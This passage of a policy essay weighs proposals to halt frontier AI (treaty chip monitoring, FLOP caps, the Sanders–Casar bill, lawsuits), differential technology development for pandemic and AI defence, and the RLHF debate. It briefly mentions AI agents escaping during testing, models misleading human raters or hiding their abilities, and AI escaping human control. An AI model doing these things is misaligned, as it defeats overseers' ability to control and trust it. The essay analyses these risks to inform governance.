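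A person can support a halt without accepting the book's conclusion. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction would justify one, and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely. However, 10% is well above the median estimates in the 2022 forecasting tournament. A lower risk could still justify a halt, but the costs of halting would then matter more.

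Legal scholars Druzin and colleagues argue that governments already have a duty to act. They rely on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that states should not delay preventing serious, irreversible harm merely because the science is uncertain. They accept that lawyers dispute the principle's exact content. Even if they are right, a government might meet a duty to regulate AI without halting it.

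In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that the statement called for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023.

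More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed the statement by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, among the signatories, which shows that concern crosses political lines. But the statement is only one sentence long and does not specify who would decide whether scientists agreed or the public had consented.

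### What would have to stop

Proposals to hold back AI differ in what they would forbid:

| Measure | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional pause | Training more capable models, until developers or regulators meet stated conditions | Use of existing models |
| Cap on training | Training runs above a set size | Smaller runs and existing models |
| Ban on superintelligence | Building AI that far exceeds human abilities | Everything that falls short of the legal definition |
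| Keeping models internal | Sale and public release | Training, testing and use inside the company |

Keeping models internal reduces misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began during a test. A company could also use an unreleased model to build a stronger one. Critics of AI fear this most, because AI might then improve too fast for people to supervise.

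A ban on superintelligence would leave most AI alone, but legislators have to define superintelligence. In September 2026, Senator Sanders and Congressman Casar proposed a bill to ban it. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. A model that can finish a day's programming and help prove the Riemann hypothesis arguably meets this definition already. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving humans or helping to design biological weapons. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, but a strict regulator could apply it to models already on sale.

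In addition to this ban, the bill would require developers to pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules and set up a system for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison.

A cap on training is easier to define, because inspectors can measure how much computing a developer uses. But that amount is only a rough guide to how dangerous the resulting system is.

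### How governments could enforce a halt

Frontier training runs depend on expensive, specialised chips that only a few companies can make, and a large data centre uses too much electricity to hide easily. Scher and colleagues would therefore focus their treaty on these chips. The United States and China would lead it, and each would make its own checks because neither would trust the other.

They measure training by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that it takes. Enforcement would work roughly like this:

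1. Governments find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory.
2. Owners move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
3. Inspectors with physical access check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this work.
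4. Officials forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, but can do smaller ones freely.
5. Governments ban research that would make general-purpose models more capable or undermine the inspections. They check compliance partly by interviewing researchers.
6. Members deny chips to countries outside the treaty and punish violators, starting with diplomacy and sanctions. If these fail, they can use other means to disrupt the project.

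The cap is strict enough that nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models.

The limit of 16 chips is meant to make secret training slow. If each H100 performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly half its top speed for low-precision arithmetic, 16 of them would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Anyone evading the limit would need either a long time or many more chips, and a larger cluster would be easier to find.

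Inspectors could detect a forbidden training run by checking only a sample of chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a record of the model they are training, so that an inspector could later compare it with the owner's account. Suppose a company secretly used 1% of its chips for a forbidden run and each of those chips held such a record. An inspector who checked 300 of the company's chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But the method works only if the records are secure and the inspector knows about all the chips.

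### What would make enforcement harder

Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, after three years the 16 hidden chips could do in 27 days what once took two years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and eventually ordinary home computers might be powerful enough to be a concern. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research for this reason, although they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea".

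A single discovery can also suddenly reduce the computing required. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut it by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Developers can also improve a finished model by training it a little further or giving it more time to work on each problem, and a cap on large training runs would leave much of this unrestricted.

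Scher and colleagues thought research limits were enforceable partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That is less reassuring now than it was in 2025, because inspectors will learn less from tracking human researchers as AI does more of the research.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would also make a halt difficult. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale in early December. In October, Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. No government can recall a model once people have copied it. If regulators waited until a closed model on sale proved dangerous, they might have only a few months before an equally capable one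 was free to download.

Open models are more than three months behind the companies' best models, because the companies' unreleased models are stronger than the ones they sell. A halt could preserve that gap, but only if the developers of open models also stopped. Scher and colleagues believed their plan would work if governments adopted it immediately, and warned that advances in AI could make it less effective. They had not tested the inspections on a real data centre whose owner was trying to cheat, and governments would need to run that test before relying on the inspections.

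### Would rivals carry on?

The most common objection to a halt is that careless developers would overtake the careful ones who stopped. Scher and colleagues partly agree. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the closest Chinese competitor would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

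In December 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed a pause by his company or by the United States alone but said he would support a global, verifiable pause that included China. He thought the chances of achieving this were very low but said "we should try" (The News International, *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China*, 2026).

Anthropic has accepted a short delay on its own. Yang (2026), in the Chinese report *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停*, describes an essay published on 30 November in which Amodei said the company had postponed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. It was also testing a rule that staff must wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. These measures suggest that a leading company can take some precautions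 without an agreement, although six weeks is much shorter than the delay of years that MIRI's researchers want.

The objection is therefore strong against a long halt by one country but much weaker against a joint halt, which would depend on inspections good enough to persuade each side that the other had stopped.

### What happens when the halt ends?

A badly designed pause could lead to a sudden jump in AI ability. Suppose that developers stop large training runs for two years but continue their research, and chip factories keep working. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and the stock of chips doubles each year, the first run after the pause could be equivalent to one with 36 times as much computing as the last run before it (3² × 2²). Developers would have skipped the models in between, in which they might have noticed warning signs.

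The jump would fall to a factor of four if researchers also stopped improving algorithms, and it would be smaller still if factories made fewer chips. Regulators could raise the cap gradually, tripling it each time and studying the new models before the next increase. This would make the end of the halt safer, but governments would have to resist pressure from companies with thousands of idle chips.

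MIRI's researchers would keep the restrictions for decades if necessary. They suggest that governments might require three things before lifting them: a field of alignment research with years of proven success, agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, and good protection against misuse. They think a five-year halt might greatly reduce the risk but might not be enough. A long halt is also dangerous because a government that suspected a secret project elsewhere might abandon the treaty and start its own.

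### Who would hold the power?

A government that tracks chips, inspects data centres and questions researchers could misuse those powers. Under the proposed treaty, the United States and China would initially run the executive council. Other countries might reasonably object to two rivals deciding what everyone else may build. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about concentrating AI in a few approved companies also applies.

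Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger but think that carrying on is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They do not expect this soon because they doubt that developers can make a superintelligence obedient, so the argument covers the possibility that they are too pessimistic about alignment. It would be more persuasive if their proposal placed firmer limits on the enforcers. They suggest multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency, but governments would have to write these safeguards into law before gaining the power to ignore them.

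### What would people lose?

A halt would delay some medicines and make many people poorer than they might have been. Nobody knows by how much. The number of lives lost would depend on how many deaths more powerful AI could prevent and how long the halt delayed it. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a halt delayed this benefit by ten years, about 60 million people would die who would otherwise have been saved, equal to 0.7% of the people now alive. Counting only people now alive, the halt would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points to save as many lives as were lost.

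If the tournament specialists' estimate of 3% is right, the halt would have to remove about a quarter of the risk. If the superforecasters' 0.38% is right, even removing all of it would not be enough. Counting future generations makes the case for a halt much stronger. But if the halt failed to reduce the risk, people would die because of it without any benefit in return.

The assumption about AI's medical benefits matters as much as the estimate of risk. If AI would prevent only 1% of deaths, the required reduction in risk falls to 0.07 percentage points. A halt on general-purpose models also need not stop all medical AI. Scher and colleagues would allow specialised systems and the continued use of existing models, which scientists are still finding new ways to apply.

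The economic cost is similarly uncertain. If stronger AI would have raised growth by one percentage point a year, the world economy would be about 9% smaller after a ten-year halt than without one. It would probably still be larger than it is today. Investors in AI companies would lose money much sooner, and many of them would lobby against a halt.

### Governments, courts and voters in late 2026

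Neither the United States nor China, the two governments that matter most, has agreed to halt AI. At the United Nations in September, Trump opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and Roll Call quotes him as saying that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". He and President Xi Jinping have nevertheless started to discuss the risks. They agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that same month, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026).

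China's government says it wants global rules to keep AI under control, but it has reacted coolly to proposals from American companies. In September, Amodei called for a worldwide slowdown while urging Washington to keep advanced chips from China. A Chinese spokesman condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). China has an obvious reason to reject a slowdown that would leave it permanently behind. When reporters asked about Amodei's December comments, a spokeswoman called for a governance framework "based on broad consensus" but did not endorse a pause.

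Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies supported the US bill, but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won control of Congress in November, which improves the prospects for regulation, though Trump could still veto a halt. In October, Bengio appealed to safety-minded staff to leave the frontier laboratories, which would require no legislation. This could slow the companies if enough scarce experts left, but they have not left in such numbers.

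On 12 November, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models, which Congress had not done. The groups are suing under California's unfair competition law. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) adds that they also want to stop AI systems from directing research into more capable ones.

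Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the defendants. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. These statements make it harder for the companies to call the danger fanciful. But the plaintiffs still have to persuade a judge that a possible future catastrophe, together with the smaller harms so far, justifies stopping an industry. A Californian court also could not bind developers in China.

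One of the four groups, the Alliance for Secure AI, had declined to endorse the Sanders and Casar ban seven weeks earlier, saying "a more measured approach is necessary". Its decision to join the lawsuit suggests that opinions were moving quickly, or that it saw a court case as a way to pressure the companies.

Polls show widespread unease, although the figures depend on the question. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten thought it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. In September, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) had reported that half of voters said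 AI was moving too fast.

Poll questions about a ban are more relevant than questions about whether AI is moving too fast, because someone can think it is and want only stricter testing. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports strong support for the bill, but most voters know little about a new bill beyond what a pollster tells them. In a 2025 poll quoted in a discussion of the *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), 64% opposed developing superhuman AI until someone had proved it safe, and only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. None of these questions required people to weigh the risk against a delayed cancer treatment or a smaller pension.

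### When responsible development becomes a halt

Supporters of responsible development and supporters of a halt could end up recommending the same thing. Suppose a developer must present a safety case, meaning a documented argument that a system is safe enough, before each major step. Development would stop if nobody could make a convincing case for the next model, and resume if researchers later found good evidence of safety. The Statement on Superintelligence is similar, because its signatories would lift their proposed ban once their conditions were met.

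How often this rule would stop development depends on how much risk it allows. Suppose regulators allow a training run only if the chance of catastrophe is below one in 10,000. If one in 50 approved safety cases contained a serious mistake, and each mistake carried a 5% chance of catastrophe, the average risk would be one in 1,000, ten times the limit, even if every safety case looked convincing. The regulators would have to refuse every application until they became much better at finding mistakes. If the limit were one in 100, they could approve most applications.

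Under the Sanders and Casar bill, companies would submit plans before development but would need final approval only before public release. An agent that escaped during testing could do damage before that final approval was required. To guard against this, regulators would have to approve the training run, and perhaps approve again before the company used the finished model for its own research.

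Some disagreements would remain. Anthropic and OpenAI accept that developers should justify their next steps, but they do not want to stop while competitors carry on. MIRI's researchers doubt that anyone will be able to make a sound case for superintelligence for a long time, and would restrict research as well as training. The Statement's demand for public support goes beyond safety, because people might believe that a superintelligence was safe and still refuse it if they did not want machines to do most of the world's work or make most of its decisions. Von Schomberg's version of responsible innovation also gives weight to that objection, since he asks whether people want a technology as well as whether it will harm them.

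## Can protective technologies be brought forward and dangerous ones delayed?

Governments unwilling to halt AI or virology could still change the order in which new technologies arrive. They could pay for better vaccines and cleaner indoor air before AI makes it much easier to design a virus, and delay the research that would most help someone design one. Supporters call this differential technology development. It offers something to both sides of the dispute because most research continues, but research that protects against the largest dangers gets help first.

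### How the approach works

In 2002, Bostrom proposed speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones. He doubted that anyone could stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and warned that one breach of a ban might be fatal if the technology could copy itself. But he thought governments and funders could influence how fast different technologies advanced. In biology, he wanted them to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

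Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. An imperfect ban can still be worthwhile, just as a lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. Public opposition has probably also made some kinds of nuclear technology too expensive to develop, even where no law forbids them.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues brought the idea into the academic debate on responsible innovation in *Differential technology development* (2022), and later renamed it "risk-sensitive innovation". They observed that responsible innovation had mostly tried to shape one technology at a time. A funder who considers many technologies together can use some of them to reduce the danger from others.

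| Kind of technology | How it reduces risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Modifies the dangerous technology | Equipment that captures carbon dioxide at a coal plant |
| Defensive | Protects people without modifying the dangerous technology | A vaccine against an engineered virus |
| Substitute | Provides similar benefits with less risk | Solar power in place of coal |

Safety technologies often work badly when added late. In the 1960s, the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with code locks. Sandberg recounts in *Differential Technology Development* that military officers resented the locks, installation lagged for years, and the codes may have been all zeros.

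Solar power is the main precedent for this approach. Governments supported it for decades while it was far more expensive than coal. The price of a panel fell by about 20% each time the total number shipped doubled, so ten doublings would cut it by about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Lower prices increased sales, which lowered prices again.

This shows that public money can bring a safer technology forward. But people still burn huge amounts of coal, oil and gas, so a cheap substitute does not remove a danger by itself. Solar panels also produce electricity that their owners can use or sell every day, whereas a pandemic vaccine has few buyers before a pandemic, so governments may have to keep paying for it indefinitely.

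### What a change in timing can achieve

Suppose a dangerous capability arrives in year 5 and the defence against it in year 9. If there is a 2% chance of catastrophe each year in between, the risk over the four years is about 8% (1 − 0.98⁴). Delaying the danger by one year and advancing the defence by two would cut the risk to 2%.

| What people do | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Risk in the gap |
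|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 5 | Year 9 | 7.8% |
| Delay the danger by one year | Year 6 | Year 9 | 5.9% |
| Advance the defence by two years | Year 5 | Year 7 | 4.0% |
| Both | Year 6 | Year 7 | 2.0% |
| Advance the defence by two years, but the same research also advances the danger by two | Year 3 | Year 7 | 7.8% |

The calculation assumes a perfect defence. If the defence removed only 80% of the danger, a risk of 0.4% a year would remain, adding up to about 8% over 20 years, as much risk as the original gap. A funder therefore has to consider both how well a defence will work and how soon it will arrive.

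Sandberg's case for changing the order in which technologies arrive starts from Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology makes possible, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops. If so, a ban can only delay a dangerous technology, and its value depends on whether people use the delay to build a defence. Nielsen disagrees, arguing that the number of possible technologies grows so quickly that people will never invent most of them. On his view, some dangers might stay undiscovered if people explored in other directions.

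### Foreseeing effects and influencing speed

The approach requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues' *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024) concludes that both are sometimes possible.

Foresight has failed badly in the past. Hiram Maxim said that his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that did not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers later used a translation of his book to help develop a stealth bomber.

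Sandberg thinks a technology's dangers are easier to predict when they come from its defining feature. Physicists knew that nuclear reactions released far more energy than chemical ones, so they could tell that a nuclear bomb would be unusually destructive before anyone built it. A scientist who makes bird flu more contagious would almost certainly see the danger. Technologies that improve in small steps or spread slowly also have more predictable effects. The effects of general-purpose technologies are the hardest to predict because these technologies have so many uses, and this is a serious problem for predicting the effects of AI.

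Speeding up a defence usually needs less cooperation than delaying a danger. A useful project needs only one willing foundation. If ten foundations consider it and each independently has a 60% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that all ten refuse is about 0.6% (0.6¹⁰). To delay a dangerous project, nearly everyone able to carry it out must hold back. However, one mistaken foundation is also enough to speed up a project that only looks protective.

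Funding has the most effect in neglected fields, where early studies tend to teach researchers the most. Scientists resist funding cuts more than new funding, so it is politically easier to fund protective technologies than to cut dangerous research. This advantage disappears if the new money comes out of their existing budgets.

### Biological defences in 2026

Pandemic defences suit this approach well because most of them would also help against natural diseases.

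Screening DNA orders could stop an attacker before they make a virus. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is, but much of this screening is voluntary. In 2023, a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the system with the FBI's approval. The team ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them.

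AI could make screening harder. *Achieving bottom-up ethical, legal, and societal implications and responsible research and innovation*, a 2026 paper on synthetic biology in Japan, warns that lists of known pathogens may become ineffective if designers can produce dangerous sequences unlike any on the list. A team led by Microsoft found this weakness in 2023, when screening programs missed many toxins that AI had redesigned. After developers updated them, the programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The team helped fix the problem before publishing, which is differential technology development on a small scale.

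The rules on screening DNA orders lag behind the software. In 2024, the American government told federally funded scientists to buy DNA only from companies that screened their orders. President Trump's May 2025 order on gain-of-function research gave officials 90 days to revise or replace this policy, and they missed the deadline. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory in the European Union. Laboratories with machines that make DNA do not have to order it, so these machines will also need built-in checks.

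Screening is a form of surveillance, and it can expose valuable research to the people who do it. Nielsen is interested in encryption that would let a company check a sequence without seeing it. Customers would have less reason to avoid a check that kept their work secret.

If a virus starts to spread, early detection gives people more time to respond. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in sewage or in samples from travellers, and may find a virus that nobody had thought to test for. SecureBio runs a programme of this kind in the United States, but most of the world has nothing similar. If infections double every three days, a system that raises the alarm when one person in 100,000 has caught the virus would do so about 20 days before one that needs one in 1,000, because a hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings. Governments would still have to act on the alarm for the extra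 time to help.

Cleaner indoor air would help against many airborne diseases, including new ones. In 2023, ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a standard for ventilating and filtering buildings to reduce infection, but it is voluntary unless a local authority adopts it. Far-ultraviolet lamps may achieve more. Their light kills microbes but hardly penetrates human skin, so the lamps can run in occupied rooms. In a 2022 experiment in a room-sized chamber, they removed about 98% of airborne bacteria within five minutes. There is much less evidence on how many infections they prevent in real buildings, and they produce some ozone, which can irritate the lungs.

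Nielsen compares this work to fire safety, which relies on safer materials, alarms and building codes rather than on matches that can't start a dangerous fire. By 2014 this was costing the United States more than $300 billion a year. He also notes that building a high-containment laboratory costs roughly $1,000 a square foot, within a small multiple of the price of property in San Francisco, an observation he believes Carl Shulman made first. The comparison suggests that rich countries could afford to protect many of their buildings. Nielsen expects the incentive to come from biological disasters that are frequent or severe enough, which would be too late if the first one were existential.

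Vaccines are the best-established defence, but they are slow to develop. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund, wants to be able to produce one in 100 days, compared with the 326 days the first covid-19 vaccine took. Work on mRNA vaccines, which scientists can adapt quickly to a new virus, would help. But governments can also delay protective technologies. In August 2025, the American health department began winding down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. It said the vaccines had failed to protect effectively against respiratory infections such as covid-19 and flu, a judgement that many scientists disputed.

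### Protection from AI, and with its help

Encryption is one of the clearest successes so far in bringing a protective technology forward. Mathematicians have known since the 1990s that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break most of the codes that protect the internet. American officials published the first standards for replacements in 2024, before anyone was known to have such a computer. A Claude model broke HAWK, a later candidate for a replacement, before anyone relied on it. But a spy can copy messages encrypted with the older codes today and read them once the computer exists, so secrets that must last for decades are already at risk.

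AI can also help people find and repair flaws in software. In the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, an American military research agency, the teams' automated systems found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43. They also found 18 genuine flaws. Models have improved greatly since then, but the same skill helps attackers, who need only one unrepaired flaw. A company could give defenders a new model before it goes on general sale. If Epoch AI's October estimate is right, they would have six or seven months before a downloadable model was equally good at hacking. That may be long enough to update a web browser but too short to update hospital equipment.

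Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his version of differential technology development "d/acc", where "acc" means acceleration and "d" stands for several words, including defensive, decentralised and democratic. He presented the idea at a summit whose subjects included computer security, biological defence, physical resilience and better ways for the public to judge information (Buterin, 2024, *The d/acc Vision*). According to CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin champions decentralized defense against AI risks*, he urges caution about AI and prefers defensive technologies to centralised control.

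Buterin's approach suits dangers that people can guard against locally. For example, a school can clean its air whether or not other schools do. The approach is less useful when a single group anywhere could cause a global disaster. Buterin seems to accept this limit, since he suggested in January 2025 that if other measures were not enough, governments might need a way to impose a temporary halt by cutting the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years while people prepared for dangerous AI.

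Alignment research is the main example of a safety technology for AI. Sandberg thinks it would be more practical to give a very capable system good motives than to contain an unruly one. He thinks disaster would be likely if such a system arrived before anyone knew how to make it safe. The case for advancing alignment research seems straightforward, unless that research also speeds up AI development.

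### Does alignment work speed up AI?

Much of this dispute concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI, helped develop it as an early step towards aligning stronger systems. OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT more polite and helpful.

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the success of ChatGPT helped start a race to build superintelligence. Alignment makes AI products more attractive to customers and governments, so companies would pay for much of it anyway. Alignment also does little to stop others from building models without the same restrictions. One group spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open language model to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic pathogen. Nielsen believes that many alignment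 researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or a similarly bad outcome more likely, although he hopes he is wrong.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano argues that RLHF did much more good than harm. He thinks companies could have achieved nearly the same commercial results by training models to imitate good answers, and that someone else would soon have developed RLHF anyway. He guesses that his work at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He argues that it also let researchers study the problems that remain once a basic method works, such as models that learn to mislead the people rating them. He also warns that keeping AI less useful might lead people to underestimate it, making progress more abrupt when they realised their mistake.

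A critic replying to the essay credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, and thought ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have. In the exchange that followed, the two sides worked out that this was about 2–5% of that year's AI investment. One estimate was that ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, but the critic suspected a larger effect because the money went more directly into the most advanced systems. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* also rejects the argument that advancing AI matters little if others would soon do the same work.

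These figures are guesses, and even four weeks is short compared with the four-year gap in the earlier example. But the benefit is as uncertain as the harm. If RLHF brought dangerous AI forward by a month and a reliable alignment method forward by a year, it shortened the gap by 11 months. If it brought no reliable method closer, it lengthened the gap by a month. The net effect therefore depends largely on whether RLHF leads to methods that work on far more capable systems. In 2026, METR gave Anthropic's alignment training little of the credit for the low risk from its models, which is not encouraging.

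Public funders can avoid part of this problem by supporting research that companies have little commercial reason to do. They might pay for tests that reveal whether a model is hiding its abilities, or for methods that let outsiders check a company's claims. Nielsen judges a project by whether it makes AI companies more powerful or builds up institutions and defences elsewhere. Christiano does not think all work on RLHF is worthwhile, and says each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure.

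### Technologies that are hard to sort

Some technologies can be either protective or dangerous, depending on who uses them. A missile shield protects cities, but a country that feels safe behind one may be more willing to attack first. Brain–computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or let companies and governments influence what people think. Spraying particles into the stratosphere might limit global warming, but it might also disrupt the Indian monsoon. Nielsen has heard some well-informed people call a technology obviously defensive and others call the same technology obviously offensive.

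Opinions about which technologies are protective also change over time. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies to promote included surveillance and superintelligence. He thought superintelligence would be dangerous whenever it came, but could help people defend against self-replicating nanomachines if it came early. Nielsen suspects that few people would now describe work on superintelligence as protective, and he expects surveillance to increase risk by default. He wonders whether people simply classify technologies by the dangers most discussed at the time.

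If a safe superintelligence could prevent engineered pandemics, every year without it would prolong that danger. Sandberg reports that some people therefore favour a cautious but speedy approach to AI. Two funders could both believe in differential technology development and still disagree about whether to speed up AI or slow it down.

Biology has a similar problem. Doctors who use viruses to deliver gene therapy want to know how a virus can avoid the immune system, and so would someone designing a weapon. Sometimes a safer technology can replace a riskier one. For example, scientists have proposed vaccines that would spread by themselves among wild animals. These would be cheap, but they could be dangerous if they mutated or if someone misused the method. A vaccine that did not spread could protect the animals with less risk, though it would probably cost more.

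Despite these examples, protective technologies can still sometimes be told apart from dangerous ones. Sandberg observes that people often agree more about what makes things safer than about whether a technology is good overall. A funder can see that a better air filter is safer than a more contagious virus without first deciding whether virology does more good than harm. Such judgements are most reliable for defences like air filters, which act directly on a known danger and have few other uses.

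### Dangers with no affordable defence

Attack can take far fewer resources than defence, as with the "recipes for ruin" that Nielsen fears. Mirror bacteria may be a real example, because they could infect crops and wild plants as well as people.

If nobody ever finds a defence, a short delay achieves much less. A danger that arrives now and carries a 2% annual risk of catastrophe has about a 64% chance of causing one over the next 50 years. Delaying it by ten years reduces that to 55%. To reduce it much further, people would have to prevent the technology altogether, or control it for as long as it remained dangerous. Differential technology development can still guide research, for example towards better ways to detect forbidden work, but it then relies on restraint for most of the protection.

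It can also be hard to know whether a defence against a particular danger is possible. If researchers haven't found one after five years, it might not exist, or they might need another ten years. A government that promised to lift a restriction once a defence was ready might have to keep it in place indefinitely.

### Does the approach need a priority rule?

Sandbrink and colleagues originally presented their proposal as part of responsible innovation. The 2022 abstract called it "a responsible innovation principle", and they had considered calling it "responsible innovation sequencing", according to their summary, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*. By December 2023, they were describing it more modestly, as one way to generate ideas that would then need broader examination, and "not a substitute for broader responsible innovation governance". The revised version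 also mentioned halting dangerous technologies, while the original abstract had mentioned only delaying them.

Bringing protective technologies forward and delaying dangerous ones has a lot in common with responsible innovation. Foreseeing a technology's effects is anticipation, and changing the timetable in response is responsiveness. The approach also needs inclusion and reflexivity, because experts disagree about which technologies are protective. Nielsen recommends regular reassessment by independent people from varied backgrounds.

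But the four dimensions of responsible innovation do not determine which of two good projects a funder should choose. Suppose a funder has $100 million to spend on either an AI system for detecting cancer or far-ultraviolet lamps for schools. Both might satisfy every requirement of responsible innovation. To choose the lamps because of the danger from engineered viruses, the funder must decide that reducing a small chance of an enormous disaster matters more than helping cancer patients with greater certainty.

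In 2002 Bostrom proposed that such choices should maximise the chance of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He called this a rule of thumb because people have other moral aims too. Sandbrink and colleagues are less strict. A government can use their approach, differential technology development, to reduce whichever risk it chooses, including climate change, but it still has to choose one. Differential technology development is therefore a form of responsible innovation that needs a separate rule for setting priorities. The choice of rule sometimes makes little difference in practice, since a health ministry that cared only about winter flu might buy the same lamps.

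## Would slower technological progress lower the total risk?

Besides changing the order of inventions, governments can change the speed of research as a whole, for example by cutting its funding or taxing the companies that do it. Many people assume that a slower pace would be safer because everyone would have longer to prepare. Some economists argue that it would be more dangerous, because existing dangers would continue to threaten humanity while it waits for the technology and wealth that could remove them.

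### State risk and transition risk

State risk builds up for as long as a vulnerable condition lasts. For example, every year that countries keep nuclear arsenals adds another chance of nuclear war. Transition risk comes once, when a technology arrives. The first superintelligence might escape human control, but if it proved safe, that danger would be over. Bostrom drew this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he called transition risk "step risk".

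Suppose humanity has to get through 50 years with a 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe and another 50 with a 0.5% annual risk before it reaches safety. The total risk is about 26%. If technology advanced twice as fast, each period would last 25 years and the total would fall to 14%. But if the danger came instead from five inventions, each with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe whenever it arrived, the total would be about 23% at any speed. In that case, slowing down would help only if people used the time to make the inventions safer, or never completed some of them.

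AI may pose both kinds of risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company whose current AI could do harm in any month it is running, while training a stronger one adds a separate danger. Slower development exposes people to the current AI for longer, and it reduces the danger of the next one only if safety researchers use the time well.

### When a delay pays

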